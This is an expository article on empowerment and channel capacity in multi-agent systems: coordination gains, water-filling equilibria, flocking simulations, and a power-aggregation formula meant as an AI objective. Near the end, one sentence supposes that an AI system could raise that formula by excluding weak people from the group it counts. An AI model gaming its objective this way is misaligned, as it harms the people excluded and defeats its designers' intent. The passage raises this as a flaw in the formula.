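In the adder world, the two actions contain 2 bits when each agent flips an independent coin. A reading of 1 could come from either agent's heater, so 1 bit is lost half the time, which leaves 1.5 bits. When the agents coordinate, their actions contain only 1.918 bits, because each is partly predictable from the other. But a reading of 1 now occurs only a third of the time, so the average loss is 0.333 bits, which leaves 1.585. Coordination gives a net gain of 0.085 bits because it reduces the variety of actions by 0.082 bits and the ambiguity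 of the reading by 0.167 bits.

A small amount of coordination is much better value, as the same calculation shows for other matching rates:

| How often the heaters match | Coordination (bits) | Information in the reading (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | 1.5097 | 0.0097 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 1.571 | 0.071 |
| 67% | 0.082 | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| 82% | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0 |
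| 100% | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

When the two agents' choices match 51% of the time, the gain is more than thirty times the amount of coordination. Ambiguity falls in proportion to the extra matches, while the loss of variety grows with their square, so the first few extra matches reduce variety very little. Above 82%, the pair would do better by flipping independent coins.

### What each member contributes

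A single number for the pair does not show how much each member can send. The *capacity region* is the set of all pairs of rates that the two agents can achieve together. If x is Anna's rate in bits per step and y is Ben's, then for any independent choice of p(a) and p(b) they can achieve all rates that satisfy

x ≤ I(A;R|B), y ≤ I(B;R|A) and x + y ≤ I(A,B;R)

The full region also includes mixtures of such rate pairs, which the agents can reach by switching between methods. Rudolf Ahlswede and Henry Liao proved this result independently in the early 1970s.

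In the heater example, each rate can be at most 1 bit per step and the sum at most 1.5. If Anna sends a full bit at every step, Ben can send at most half a bit. He can reach that rate by spreading his message over many steps, even though a reader who doesn't know Anna's choices learns his choice only when the meter reads 0 or 2, which is half the time. Once the reader has worked out Ben's choices, they can subtract his heater's contribution from each reading to find all of Anna's. If Anna and Ben swap these roles half the time, each sends 0.75 bits per step on average.

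Capdepuy and colleagues do not work out what the coordinated optimum does to each member of the adder world. Applying the formulas to Anna gives figures that are not in their paper, and Ben's are the same:

| Information about the reading (bits) | Independent coins | Coordinated optimum |
|---|---|---|
| From Anna's action, given Ben's | 1 | 0.918 |
| From Anna's action alone, as observed | 0.5 | 0.667 |
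| From Anna's action alone, if someone sets it from outside | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first figure falls by exactly the amount of coordination. Someone who knows what Ben did can still learn from the reading what Anna did, but under the plan they could already partly guess it. The second figure rises because Anna's action now also predicts Ben's, so the figure includes some of his influence on the meter. The third figure doesn't change because intervening on Anna's heater removes the link between her action and Ben's.

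Coordination makes both members look more influential if we measure observed information, but less influential if we measure information given the other's action. Neither measure is a capacity. Anna can still depart from the plan, so if she knows Ben's action, her empowerment is 1 bit with or without the plan.

### Where the extra information comes from

Anna and Ben need something in common to coordinate. Suppose they both see the same fair coin toss at each step. Each follows the coin 79% of the time, turning the heater on for heads and off for tails, and does the opposite the rest of the time. Their heaters then match two-thirds of the time, and the meter carries the full 1.585 bits. Of these, 0.43 bits are about the coin and only 1.15 bits come from choices Anna and Ben made themselves, compared with 1.5 bits when they ignored the coin.

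Capdepuy and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. Given the shared signal C, the agents' remaining choices are independent, so they can carry no more information than the total capacity. Averaging over different signals does not change this. I(A,B;R|C) therefore never exceeds the total capacity, and a shared signal does not let the agents send more information of their own.

Whether the pair has gained power therefore depends on what counts as part of the composite agent. If the signal comes from a planner who is part of it, the composite agent has 1.585 bits of empowerment. If the signal comes from outside, Anna and Ben are partly relaying someone else's information.

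Some kinds of correlation can raise capacity above what a shared coin allows, even though they don't let the agents send each other messages. Seshadri and colleagues studied a channel based on a puzzle called the magic square game. Its total capacity is at most 3.02 bits without entanglement, but senders who share entangled quantum particles can reach 3.17 bits. Fawzi and Fermé (2022), in *Multiple-Access Channel Coding with Non-Signaling Correlations*, allowed any correlation that cannot by itself carry a message, including kinds that quantum physics does not permit. When the two senders and the receiver share such correlations, the adder world can carry 1.5425 bits without errors. If each sender shares them only with the receiver, the capacity region does not grow.

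### Three kinds of interference

Capdepuy and colleagues sort two-agent worlds into classes according to what coordination can achieve in them.

In a *non-interfering* world, each agent controls something separate. If Anna and Ben each have a desk lamp with its own switch, total and joint capacity are both 2 bits. Coordination doesn't help and can reduce the information sent. If Ben always copied Anna, the lamps would carry only 1 bit.

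In a *weakly interfering* world, coordination does not raise the pair's capacity, but it lets the two agents share that capacity in new ways. An example is an exclusive-or, which works like a staircase lamp with two switches. Total and joint capacity are both 1 bit, since Anna has full control whenever Ben leaves his switch alone. If they act independently and neither knows what the other is doing, each can send at most about 0.21 bits when both send at the same time. If a shared signal indicates whose turn it is, each can send 0.5 bits.

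In a *strongly interfering* world, joint capacity is higher than total capacity. Suppose two directors vote yes or no on a proposal. If they agree, the company does what they voted for, and if they disagree, it tosses a coin. The decision can carry at most 0.5 bits if they vote independently, because chance decides half the time, but it can carry 1 bit if they always vote alike. The directors must also coordinate to guarantee a particular sequence of decisions.

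The directors need a full bit of coordination to gain half a bit of capacity, much more than the gain in the adder world requires. When they vote independently, one director's vote adds 0.31 bits of information about the decision for someone who knows the other vote. The company gains the most control when the directors always vote alike, but then one vote adds no information for someone who knows the other, because the other already reveals the decision.

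The 2012 definition of strong interference also requires that coordination make new combinations of individual rates possible. Coordination does this for the directors, who can take turns, but it did not for the adder world in the simulations in Capdepuy's thesis. The thesis uses only the difference between the two capacities, and by that criterion both examples interfere strongly.

### Two agents in a corridor

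A small change in what agents can do may put them in a different class. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents in a corridor one tile wide. The agents moved at the same time and could not share a tile. An agent that tried to move onto an occupied tile stayed where it was, unless the other agent was moving out of the way. If both tried to enter the same empty tile, a fair coin decided who got it. The agents started next to each other, one tile apart, or two tiles apart. In one version they could only move left or right, and in the other they could also stay.

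| Starting position | Left or right: total / joint (bits) | Left, right or stay: total / joint (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 / 2 | 2.92 / 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 / 2 | 3.17 / 3.17 |

When the agents can only move left or right, they can bump into each other but never interfere in the technical sense, because the four pairs of moves always lead to distinguishable results. For instance, if touching agents both try to move toward each other, neither moves, and no other pair of moves leaves both in place.

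Once the agents can also stay, bumping into each other may look the same as standing still. When the agents are touching, four of the nine pairs of actions leave both where they were, so there are only six distinct results, which give at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Independent agents stay where they were too often to reach this maximum, and they lose 0.085 bits, the same as in the adder world. When one empty tile separates the agents, the only ambiguous collision happens when both try to enter it, because the result looks the same as one agent moving and the other staying. A coordinated pair can avoid this collision and choose among the other eight pairs of actions, which gives 3 bits. Independent agents can rule it out only if one of them never moves inward.

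The extra action therefore increases what the pair can do, but also creates a need for coordination. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that agents that maximize empowerment would tend either to coordinate or to move apart until their actions no longer interfere. This experiment covers only one step and a known starting position. Over several steps, the agents might have to use some of their moves to signal to each other, leaving fewer for other purposes.

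### Coordination can do more than double capacity

Joint capacity was at most twice total capacity in all of the sampled worlds. The two directors are exactly at that limit. Searches with other numbers of actions also produced no exception, and Capdepuy and colleagues wrote that coordination apparently can't more than double capacity. Capdepuy had earlier conjectured this only for worlds with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and had not found a proof.

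The claim is false for larger worlds. A counterexample is a bank that carries out an order only if two managers both enter it. If their entries differ, the bank does nothing and keeps no record of them. If each manager can enter any of 15 orders, there are 16 possible outcomes, one for each order and one where nothing happens. The managers can coordinate to make all 16 equally likely, so their joint capacity is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

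Now suppose the managers choose independently. The first enters order i with probability pᵢ and the second with probability qᵢ, so the bank carries it out with probability pᵢqᵢ. If s is the sum of these products, nothing happens with probability 1 − s. The information sent is again the entropy of the outcome:

I = Σ pᵢqᵢ log₂ [1/(pᵢqᵢ)] + (1 − s) log₂ [1/(1 − s)]

An upper bound follows in three steps:

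1. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the first term splits into Σ qᵢ · pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) and Σ pᵢ · qᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ).
2. For any probability x, the quantity x log₂(1/x) is at most about 0.531, which it reaches when x is about 0.37.
3. The qᵢ add up to one, and so do the pᵢ. Each of the two sums is therefore an average of numbers no larger than 0.531. The last term is at most 0.531 as well, so I is at most 1.592 bits.

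Coordination thus multiplies the managers' capacity by more than 2.5. The upper bound doesn't depend on the number of orders, so even with a million orders, independent managers can't reach 1.6 bits, while coordinated ones have almost 20. With only two orders, the bank is the adder world with different labels, so total capacity is at least 1.5 bits for any longer list too. The search in the 2012 paper could easily have missed such cases, since the upper bound guarantees a violation only when there are at least nine orders.

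The "signalling game" published by Seshadri and colleagues has almost the same structure. Each of two players receives a question and must name the question the other received. A channel outputs both questions if both players are right, and a random pair otherwise. Each combination of question and answer for one player matches exactly one combination for the other, like the managers' orders. As the number of questions grows, joint capacity rises without limit.

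Seshadri et al. are mistaken in adding that total capacity falls to zero. If one player always sends the same combination, the other can choose whether to match it, which carries nearly 1 bit when there are many questions. The bound of 1.592 bits also applies, because replacing "nothing happens" with a random output can only remove information. They are therefore still right that the gap between the two capacities can be arbitrarily large.

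A limit of two does hold when two agents can coordinate only by watching earlier outputs of the channel. The information theorist Joy Thomas proved in 1987 that k senders coordinating this way can achieve at most k times the total capacity. Two managers who never speak but see what the bank did with each earlier order must therefore stay below 3.2 bits per order, however long the list. Capdepuy and colleagues cited this result as related to their own observation, but joint capacity makes the much stronger assumption that the agents can agree on any plan in advance.

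### How far a little cooperation goes

Real groups rarely have a perfect shared plan. Communication engineers have therefore studied senders who each have their own message and can exchange only a limited number of bits before they transmit. The engineers count only the messages that get through, so information from a shared coin does not inflate the result.

*On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) explains that if the senders talk directly to each other, the gain in capacity is never more than the number of bits they exchange. Mutual information of 0.0003 bits between the heaters' actions can raise capacity by 0.0097 bits, but Anna and Ben would have to exchange at least 0.0097 bits to use that capacity for their own messages. The mutual information can therefore be much smaller than the conversation needed to produce it.

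A *cooperation facilitator*, which has access to both messages and sends short hints to the senders, can do much better. *On the Power of Cooperation* constructs a channel in which each sender has 2ᵐ possible actions. A table marks each pair of actions as good or bad, and the channel delivers good pairs perfectly and erases bad ones. Most pairs are bad, but every row has at least one good pair in any sufficiently long block of columns.

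The first sender's message selects a row, and the second's selects a block of columns. The second sender can't tell which column in the block is good, because that depends on the row. The facilitator knows both messages and sends a hint that identifies a good column. Hints only slightly longer than log₂ m bits are enough. With them, the senders can deliver nearly 2m bits per step, compared with at most about 1.24m without them when m is large. The gain grows in proportion to m, so it is almost exponential in the length of the hints.

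This channel was designed to produce a large gain, but small hints are also valuable in ordinary channels. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) proves that for a whole class of channels, the gain per bit of hint tends to infinity as the hints get shorter. Its examples include the adder world and a channel that adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the senders' signals. In the Gaussian channel, with two senders and a facilitator who knows both messages, the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the hint rate. The heaters follow the same pattern, since small amounts of coordination in the table above yield a gain of about 0.59 times their square root. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation* (2015), shows that large gains occur in all two-sender channels outside a special class.

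These results count the bits the facilitator sends, but not those it receives. To give useful hints, it has to learn something about each sender's upcoming message, and the theorem assumes a fixed, nonzero flow of such information. This is like measuring how much communication a firm needs to coordinate by the length of the manager's instructions, while ignoring the reports the manager had to read.

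*Every Bit Counts* (2021) shows that over a finite number of steps n, even a single bit from the facilitator increases the combined rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the extra information sent over the whole transmission grows like √n. Most of these results require only that errors be rare on average. *Negligible Cooperation* (2019) also considers a stricter standard, under which errors must be rare for every possible pair of messages. In channels where this standard lowers the capacity of independent senders, an arbitrarily small rate of hints can make the capacity jump suddenly.

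Members of a real team often share some information already, because they have read the same briefing or watched the same events, so a facilitator may not help them as much. *On the Benefit of Cooperation in Relay Networks* (Kosut, Effros and Langberg, 2022) examines relays that all receive a transmission from one source and pass it on to one destination. The relays can coordinate to some extent using what they all received. The paper gives conditions under which the first few hints from a facilitator still bring a disproportionately large gain.

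## When each sub-agent seeks its own empowerment

Joint capacity measures how much agents could influence the world if they followed a common plan, but sub-agents often don't have one. Several researchers have simulated groups in which each agent moves towards situations that give it more empowerment. In some groups, one agent gains control by reducing another's, and in others, the agents settle into patterns that preserve some control for everyone.

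### Company and crowding on a grid

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) asked when two agents gain control by being together. They placed two agents with L-shaped bodies of various sizes on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap around. At each step, both agents moved one tile in one of four directions unless their bodies would have overlapped, though in one condition they could pass through each other. Each agent sensed its own position (6 bits) and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's position. Each sensed bit had a 20% chance of taking a random value.

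Sharing more information raised empowerment, but only if the agents could collide. Bigger bodies also raised empowerment, but past a certain size the agents blocked each other too often. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that agents gain when they interact and also know something about each other, and they saw this as a natural drive towards collective behaviour.

The effect is tiny, less than 0.02 bits, and it depends on the experiment's form of empowerment, which assumes that the agent does not know where it starts. On a wrapped grid, such an agent's final position carries no information about its move, because every tile is equally likely whichever way it went. Collisions provide some information. An agent that tried to move east is more likely to end up with the other agent just to its east, but it can detect this only if it senses where the other agent is. If it knew both starting positions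 and had exact sensors, it would have 2 bits of empowerment, the maximum for four actions, even without collisions. The experiment therefore shows that an agent that does not know its starting position can use other agents as landmarks, but it gives little reason to think that the presence of other agents increases control in general.

A second experiment varied how crowded the grid was. One-tile agents moved at random and sensed only how many others were nearby on each of four sides. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was almost empty or almost full, and peaked in between. An agent's moves change nothing it can sense in an empty grid, and it cannot move in a full one. When the calculation took the agent's current reading into account, the density at which empowerment peaked also depended on the range of its sensors. Capdepuy and colleagues compared this to a biological niche, in which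 an animal's body suits some surroundings better than others. Open space lowers empowerment here only because the agents sense nothing but one another. The robot described earlier, which senses its position, has the most empowerment in the open.

In the third experiment, a thousand agents used such measurements to choose their moves on a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 tiles. Each agent sensed only the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. After the agents had made a million random moves, the researchers calculated the empowerment associated with each sensor reading. From then on, every agent moved towards the reachable reading with the highest empowerment, and the researchers updated the empowerment values with the new data after each further million moves.

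The agents gathered into dense clusters, some of which were surrounded by a ring of other agents that looked like a membrane. In other phases, the grid split into areas of different density, or clusters pulsed between high and low density. All the stable structures were temporary. Clusters changed what a move would do, which changed the calculated values and therefore the agents' behaviour. In one run, empowerment rose quickly between about the 65th and the 130th update as a structure formed and reinforced the behaviour that had produced it.

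Empowerment in that run stayed below 0.007 bits, probably because a count of neighbours doesn't show which side they are on, so an agent can seldom tell how a move will change the count. The agents also all followed one table of values built from their pooled experience, so they were less independent than separate individuals would be.

### One agent's signal is another's noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for continuous systems such as linked machines. The method treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future and as noise to every other agent's future. Engineers call this an *interference channel*. It resembles a room where several couples are talking and each listener wants to hear only one speaker. In the previous section's multiple-access channel, by contrast, all the senders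 shared one receiver.

The method first works out how the whole system would move over the time horizon if nobody acted. It then calculates how much a small action by each agent would change each agent's final reading. Close to the undisturbed path, the change in agent n's reading is approximately

Yₙ = Fₙₙaₙ + Σ Fₙₘaₘ + Zₙ

The sum runs over all the other agents m. The matrix Fₙₙ contains agent n's effects on itself, Fₙₘ contains agent m's effects on agent n, and Zₙ is sensor noise. To measure empowerment, the method imagines that every agent tries out random Gaussian actions within a fixed budget. A covariance matrix Sₘ records how agent m spreads its budget over its possible actions. The *effective noise* that agent n faces is then

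Nₙ = (covariance of Zₙ) + Σ Fₙₘ Sₘ Fₙₘᵀ

Once this noise is known, agent n's problem is the same as that of a single agent, and water-filling gives the best way to spend its budget. But any change in its spending changes the noise for the others. Shah and colleagues therefore use a loop called *iterative water-filling*:

1. Start with any division of each agent's budget.
2. Calculate the first agent's effective noise from the other agents' current divisions.
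3. Find the first agent's best division by water-filling.
4. Do the same for each of the other agents in turn, always using the latest divisions.
5. Repeat the round until the divisions hardly change, then calculate each agent's empowerment.

If the loop settles, it has reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own division.

Suppose Anna and Ben are in separate boats joined by an elastic rope. Each can push their own boat lengthways or sideways with a gain of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a power budget of 6. Each push also moves the other boat in the same direction with a gain of 0.71, which adds half the push's power to the other boat's noise.

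If Anna only pushes lengthways and Ben only pushes sideways, they don't disturb each other's signals, and each has ½ log₂ 7 = 1.40 bits of empowerment. But Anna's noise is 1 lengthways and 4 sideways, so she can raise her empowerment to 1.46 bits by water-filling, which puts 4.5 of her budget into lengthways pushes and 1.5 into sideways ones. Ben's noise is then 3.25 lengthways and 1.75 sideways, and his best response is to put 2.25 into lengthways pushes and 3.75 into sideways ones. As they keep taking turns, the difference between the two parts of the budget halves each time, from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 and so on. Both approach an equal split, which gives each of them only 1.14 bits. Each change raises the empowerment of the person who makes it, but both end up with about a fifth less than they started with.

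Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008) proved in *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* that a game of this kind always has an equilibrium. If the interference is small enough, the equilibrium is also unique, and the loop reaches it from any starting point, even if some agents update more often than others or use outdated information. The exact condition depends on the agents' sensors and actions. For the boats, the interference is small enough if a push adds less than its own power to the other boat's noise.

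If a push instead added twice its power, the original arrangement, with Anna pushing lengthways and Ben sideways, and its reverse would both be equilibria, and the starting point would determine which one the loop reached. The stronger interference would leave both people better off, because each would keep to one direction and have 1.40 bits. But if both began by favouring the same direction and updated at the same time, they would keep switching directions together for ever. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) describes a common remedy for such cycles, in which each agent moves only part of the way towards its new division.

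These complications do not arise in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where each agent senses a single number, its angle. Because an agent has only one reading to influence, the best way to allocate its budget does not depend on the noise, so the loop settles after one round. The experiments therefore show how the measure affects behaviour but do not test the loop in difficult conditions.

An *egoistic* agent chooses the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest, and an *altruistic* agent does the same for one particular other agent's empowerment. When choosing, each agent assumes that the others will do nothing, although empowerment is calculated as if they act at random with their whole budgets. Neither assumption describes what the others actually do. A predictable partner causes less uncertainty than random trial actions would, so the method may understate how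 much control an agent has alongside one.

### Two pendulums on one tendon

Shah and colleagues first applied the method to two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. A single pendulum has the most empowerment when upright. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

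With two egoistic agents, the result depended on their relative strength. If one was much stronger, it usually swung itself upright and stayed there, and its pull on the tendon held the weaker one back. If their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. Shah and colleagues call this cooperation, though neither agent was trying to help the other. Each agent generally had less empowerment in this state than a much stronger agent had when it dominated. Below a torque of about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent ever swung upright.

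The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand pendulum reached the upright position over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not when both agents were egoists. It needed less torque when the right-hand agent was stronger.

### A flock that divides

The second system was a simulated flock of 125 agents, based on a standard model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. The agents move at constant speed and tend to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Shah and colleagues added a control that let each agent speed up or slow down its own turning. Each agent sensed only its own heading.

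Without this control, the flock soon flew in one direction. Average empowerment fell steadily as the flock aligned, because neighbours pull back any agent that tries to turn away. When every agent used its control egoistically, average empowerment stayed much higher. The agents first formed thin strands, then gathered into a single band containing two streams moving in opposite directions. The order parameter, which is 1 when all headings agree and 0 when they cancel out, stayed near zero.

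Opposing streams probably help because the pulls from neighbours moving in opposite directions offset each other, so an agent's own steering has more effect. Nobody had programmed the agents to form streams or to value independence, yet they preserved control over their individual headings by giving up any common direction.

Alignment can increase empowerment as well as reduce it. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, studied the Ising model, a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to copy their neighbours. They treated each site as an agent that can flip or stay as it is, and that senses how far it agrees with its four neighbours. If two neighbours point up and two point down, flipping does not change what the site senses, so its empowerment is zero. Otherwise its empowerment is 1 bit. Average empowerment was therefore highest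 when the sites were most strongly aligned.

The results differ because the agents can do and sense different things. A site in the grid can always flip, and alignment makes the flip more noticeable, whereas an agent in the flock has to steer against its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also mention a 2019 simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible formed a cohesive, aligned flock.

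### Ninety-nine agents serving one

In another version with 100 agents, Shah and colleagues made one agent an egoistic "leader" and the other 99 altruistic towards it. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 aligned with one another, while the leader moved in the opposite direction.

The word "leader" is misleading, since none of the others followed it. Its empowerment measured control over its own heading, not power to direct the flock. It was like a person free to walk anywhere while everyone else marches in step. The others gave up much of their freedom of direction to make this possible.

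The case shows that a group can concentrate capacity in a part that is neither strong nor in command. An observer who looked only at the leader would see a very capable agent, but the leader would lose that capacity if the other 99 stopped serving it. The leader's high empowerment also doesn't show that the group as a whole can do more.

### A companion with mixed motives

An agent need not be wholly egoistic or wholly altruistic. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a player in a dungeon game. They wanted it to be helpful in situations that its designers had not foreseen and without knowing the player's goals. At each turn it chooses the action with the highest expected value of

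0.5 × E(player) + 0.3 × E(transfer) + 0.2 × E(companion)

The first term is the player's own empowerment, and the last is the companion's. *Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. It measures how much the companion could affect what the player experiences. The expected values account for the different moves the player might make.

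The player's empowerment term makes the companion shoot an enemy, because the player's empowerment would fall to zero if the enemy killed the player. The companion's own empowerment term makes it try to stay alive, but by itself would keep it in the middle of a room, where it has the most freedom to move. The transfer term makes it follow the player into a narrow corridor, because it can affect the player only from nearby.

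Guckelsberger and colleagues had to correct two problems with the companion's behavior. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies. The companion, which looked only two turns ahead, therefore ignored injuries that were not immediately life-threatening. They changed its model so that actions fail more often as health declines, and the companion began to protect the player earlier. The companion also tended to avoid the player, who carried a weapon and could in principle have shot it. They solved this by making it disregard any player move that would probably kill it, which amounts to a minimal form of trust.

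The weights matter most when the two characters' interests conflict. In one scenario, enemies threatened both at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and let the player take the damage, then killed the player's attacker. If the next hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself. The designers found the weights by trial and error and warn that these might not suit another game. They tested the formula in a few hand-built scenes without human players, so the results show that it can produce helpful behaviour, but not how reliably.

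The transfer term also counts unwelcome influence. A companion that can shoot the player has more influence over the player's future than one that can't, and only the other terms discourage it from shooting. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses the same approach to create enemies, which maximize their own empowerment while minimizing the player's. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) measures influence on another agent's later actions instead of its sensors, and trains each agent to increase the influence that others have on it. This makes the agent more responsive, or "plastic" in Abel and colleagues' term. Someone outside the partnership may still lose empowerment, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* found for bystanders near a helpful assistant.

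### The group as one agent

None of these experiments measured what the group could do as a single agent. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that agents do not automatically maximize their joint empowerment when each maximizes its own. They may even score high individually by doing nothing useful. If one agent can send any of 1,024 messages and another always echoes it, the sender has 10 bits of empowerment per exchange, although the pair accomplishes nothing.

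For Anna and Ben's boats, the original version with the weaker interference is simple enough to compare the quantities directly:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Anna's and Ben's individual empowerment at equilibrium, added together | 2.28 |
| Total capacity, if they choose independently and an observer reads both boats' positions | 3.61 |
| Joint capacity, if one captain directs both boats and reads both positions | 4.21 |

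In the individual figures, each person's effect on the other boat counts only as a disturbance. A captain in charge of both boats can also use that effect to move the pair. The captain reaches the maximum by always making both boats push the same way, so that the pushes reinforce each other.

In Shah and colleagues' model, the sum of the individual figures cannot exceed the group's total capacity, because the calculation for each agent counts the other agents' actions as noise. The sum is therefore a minimum for the group's capacity, which may be much higher. The egoistic flock has a higher minimum than the aligned one, but either flock could have the greater capacity as a single agent.

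Shah and colleagues suggest that groups whose members have high empowerment may be especially easy to steer towards an outside goal. They compare such groups to ants carrying a load, where one informed ant can redirect the whole team. They have not yet tested this idea, and an aligned flock would be an obvious test case. The pull of the neighbours resists an agent that turns alone, but not a turn that all the agents make together. An aligned flock could therefore have considerable control over its common heading while each member has very little control over its own.

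## Adding up power across a group

Suppose a reorganisation gives Anna more control over her work and Ben less. Anna's individual power, a measure of how reliably she could reach a range of goals, rises from 2 bits to 5, while Ben's falls from 2 bits to 1. Whether the pair has gained overall depends on how we combine the two figures.

The sum rises from 4 bits to 6, but it would also rise if Ben lost everything, as long as Anna gained enough. The minimum falls from 2 bits to 1, but it ignores whatever happens to Anna while she stays ahead of Ben. Heitzig and Potham derive a total between these extremes, in which a bit counts for less the more power a person already has:

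P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people in the group, and I is each person's individual power. The parameter ξ (xi) is positive, and the larger it is, the more the total depends on those with the least power. With ξ = 2, the three totals compare as follows:

| Situation | Anna (bits) | Ben (bits) | Sum | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Anna gains, Ben keeps what he has | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.98 |
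| Anna gains, Ben loses a little | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 3.58 |
| Anna gains, Ben loses half his options | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.99 |

The sum rises with every change. The minimum stays the same when only Anna's power changes and falls whenever Ben loses anything. P rises when Anna gains a lot and Ben loses a little, but falls when Ben loses half his options. As ξ approaches zero, P's ranking of situations approaches the sum's, and as ξ grows, it approaches the minimum's. The reorganisation raises P when ξ is below about 0.88 and lowers it when ξ is above that.

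### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to raise a long-term version of P, so they derive it from requirements that such a system should meet. The argument has four steps:

1. P depends only on the members' individual power, regardless of who has which amount, and it rises continuously with each member's power. Someone who is equally powerful in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, P must then have the form F(Σ f(I)), where F and f are increasing functions.
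2. A delay that affects everyone alike should not change any rankings. If every goal takes one step longer, all capabilities shrink by the same factor, and everyone loses the same number of bits (0.15 with a discount factor of 0.95 and ζ = 2). The only functions f that preserve all rankings under such a shift are a straight line, a growing exponential, and −2^(−ξI), up to constants.
3. Adding an all-powerful person to the group should not change P. A person's contribution f(I) must therefore approach zero as their power grows, which only −2^(−ξI) does.
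4. For a single person, P should add up across independent games, as individual power does. This makes F a logarithm.

In the third step, Heitzig and Potham also use one of two axioms. The first is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger person stays at least as powerful as the weaker one. The second is that some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Neither seems necessary, because the all-powerful newcomer already rules out the other two functions. Anyone who accepts the first three steps therefore also accepts inequality aversion, although none of those steps is explicitly about inequality.

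The second step has a gap because the axiom, as Heitzig and Potham state it, never applies. Every state must satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals, so one of their capabilities is always 1, and no delay can shrink it. One can repair the derivation by requiring directly that rankings stay the same when everyone gains or loses the same number of bits.

### Losses that no gain can make up for

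If four people have 1 bit of power each and ξ is 2, each contributes 2⁻² = ¼ to the sum inside the logarithm, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them then falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 2⁰ = 1. The other three contribute less as they gain power, but their contributions never reach zero, so however much they gain, the sum stays above 1 and P stays below its original value of 0.

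With a fourth other person, compensation becomes possible. The sum starts at 1.25 and ends up lower if each of the four rises above 2 bits. In general, the others' gains cannot compensate for the loss if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them. To prevent gains to the whole of humanity from outweighing one person's loss, ξ would have to be about 33, at which point P is practically the minimum.

The formula protects every bit of a person's choice equally, although Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting the last bit. Only differences in power affect the rankings, so if the three others start at 10 bits, a fall from 10 bits to 9 (losing half of about a thousand options) is just as impossible to make up for as a fall from 1 bit to 0 (losing one's only choice).

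They acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. But P differs from such rights because the protection it gives one person depends on how much power the others have. If Anna has 1 bit and Ben has none, taking Anna's bit and giving Ben 2 bits raises P, although a right would normally protect Anna's last bit.

The formula also doesn't always favour equal shares of resources. Heitzig and Potham show that it does if power grows in proportion to resources, but not if power grows steeply enough. Suppose m units of money give a person m² bits of power. With ξ = 2 and one unit to share, an equal split gives each of two people 0.25 bits and a P of −0.5, while giving everything to one person yields a higher P of −0.32. With four units, the equal split yields a far higher P.

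P is suitable only for comparing situations with the same people. If n people have the same individual power I, then P = ξI − log₂ n, so every newcomer with finite power lowers the total. An AI system that could influence who counts as a member could raise P by excluding weak members. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings, similar to those in welfare theory.

Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective first combines people's power at each moment, then combines those totals over time. Because P doesn't depend on who has which amount, the objective has the same value whether Anna and Ben take turns having 2 bits while the other has none, or Anna always has 2 bits and Ben never has any. Heitzig and Potham also give a version that first calculates each person's lifetime power, which can produce different values for these two cases. They prefer to combine power across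 people first for practical reasons, such as being able to compare the power of different generations.

### Additivity and the power of subgroups

The fourth step of the derivation applies only to one person, because P cannot be additive across separate games for several people. Suppose one game gives Anna 2 bits and Ben none, and a separate game does the reverse. With ξ = 2, P is −0.09 in each game, which adds up to about −0.17. But if Anna and Ben play both games, each has 2 bits in total, and P for the combination is 3. Adding the separate figures leaves out the fact that the second game makes up for the inequality in the first.

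The conflict is between additivity and inequality aversion, although Heitzig and Potham attribute the problem to the delay axiom. A plain sum of individual power satisfies the delay axiom and is additive for any number of people.

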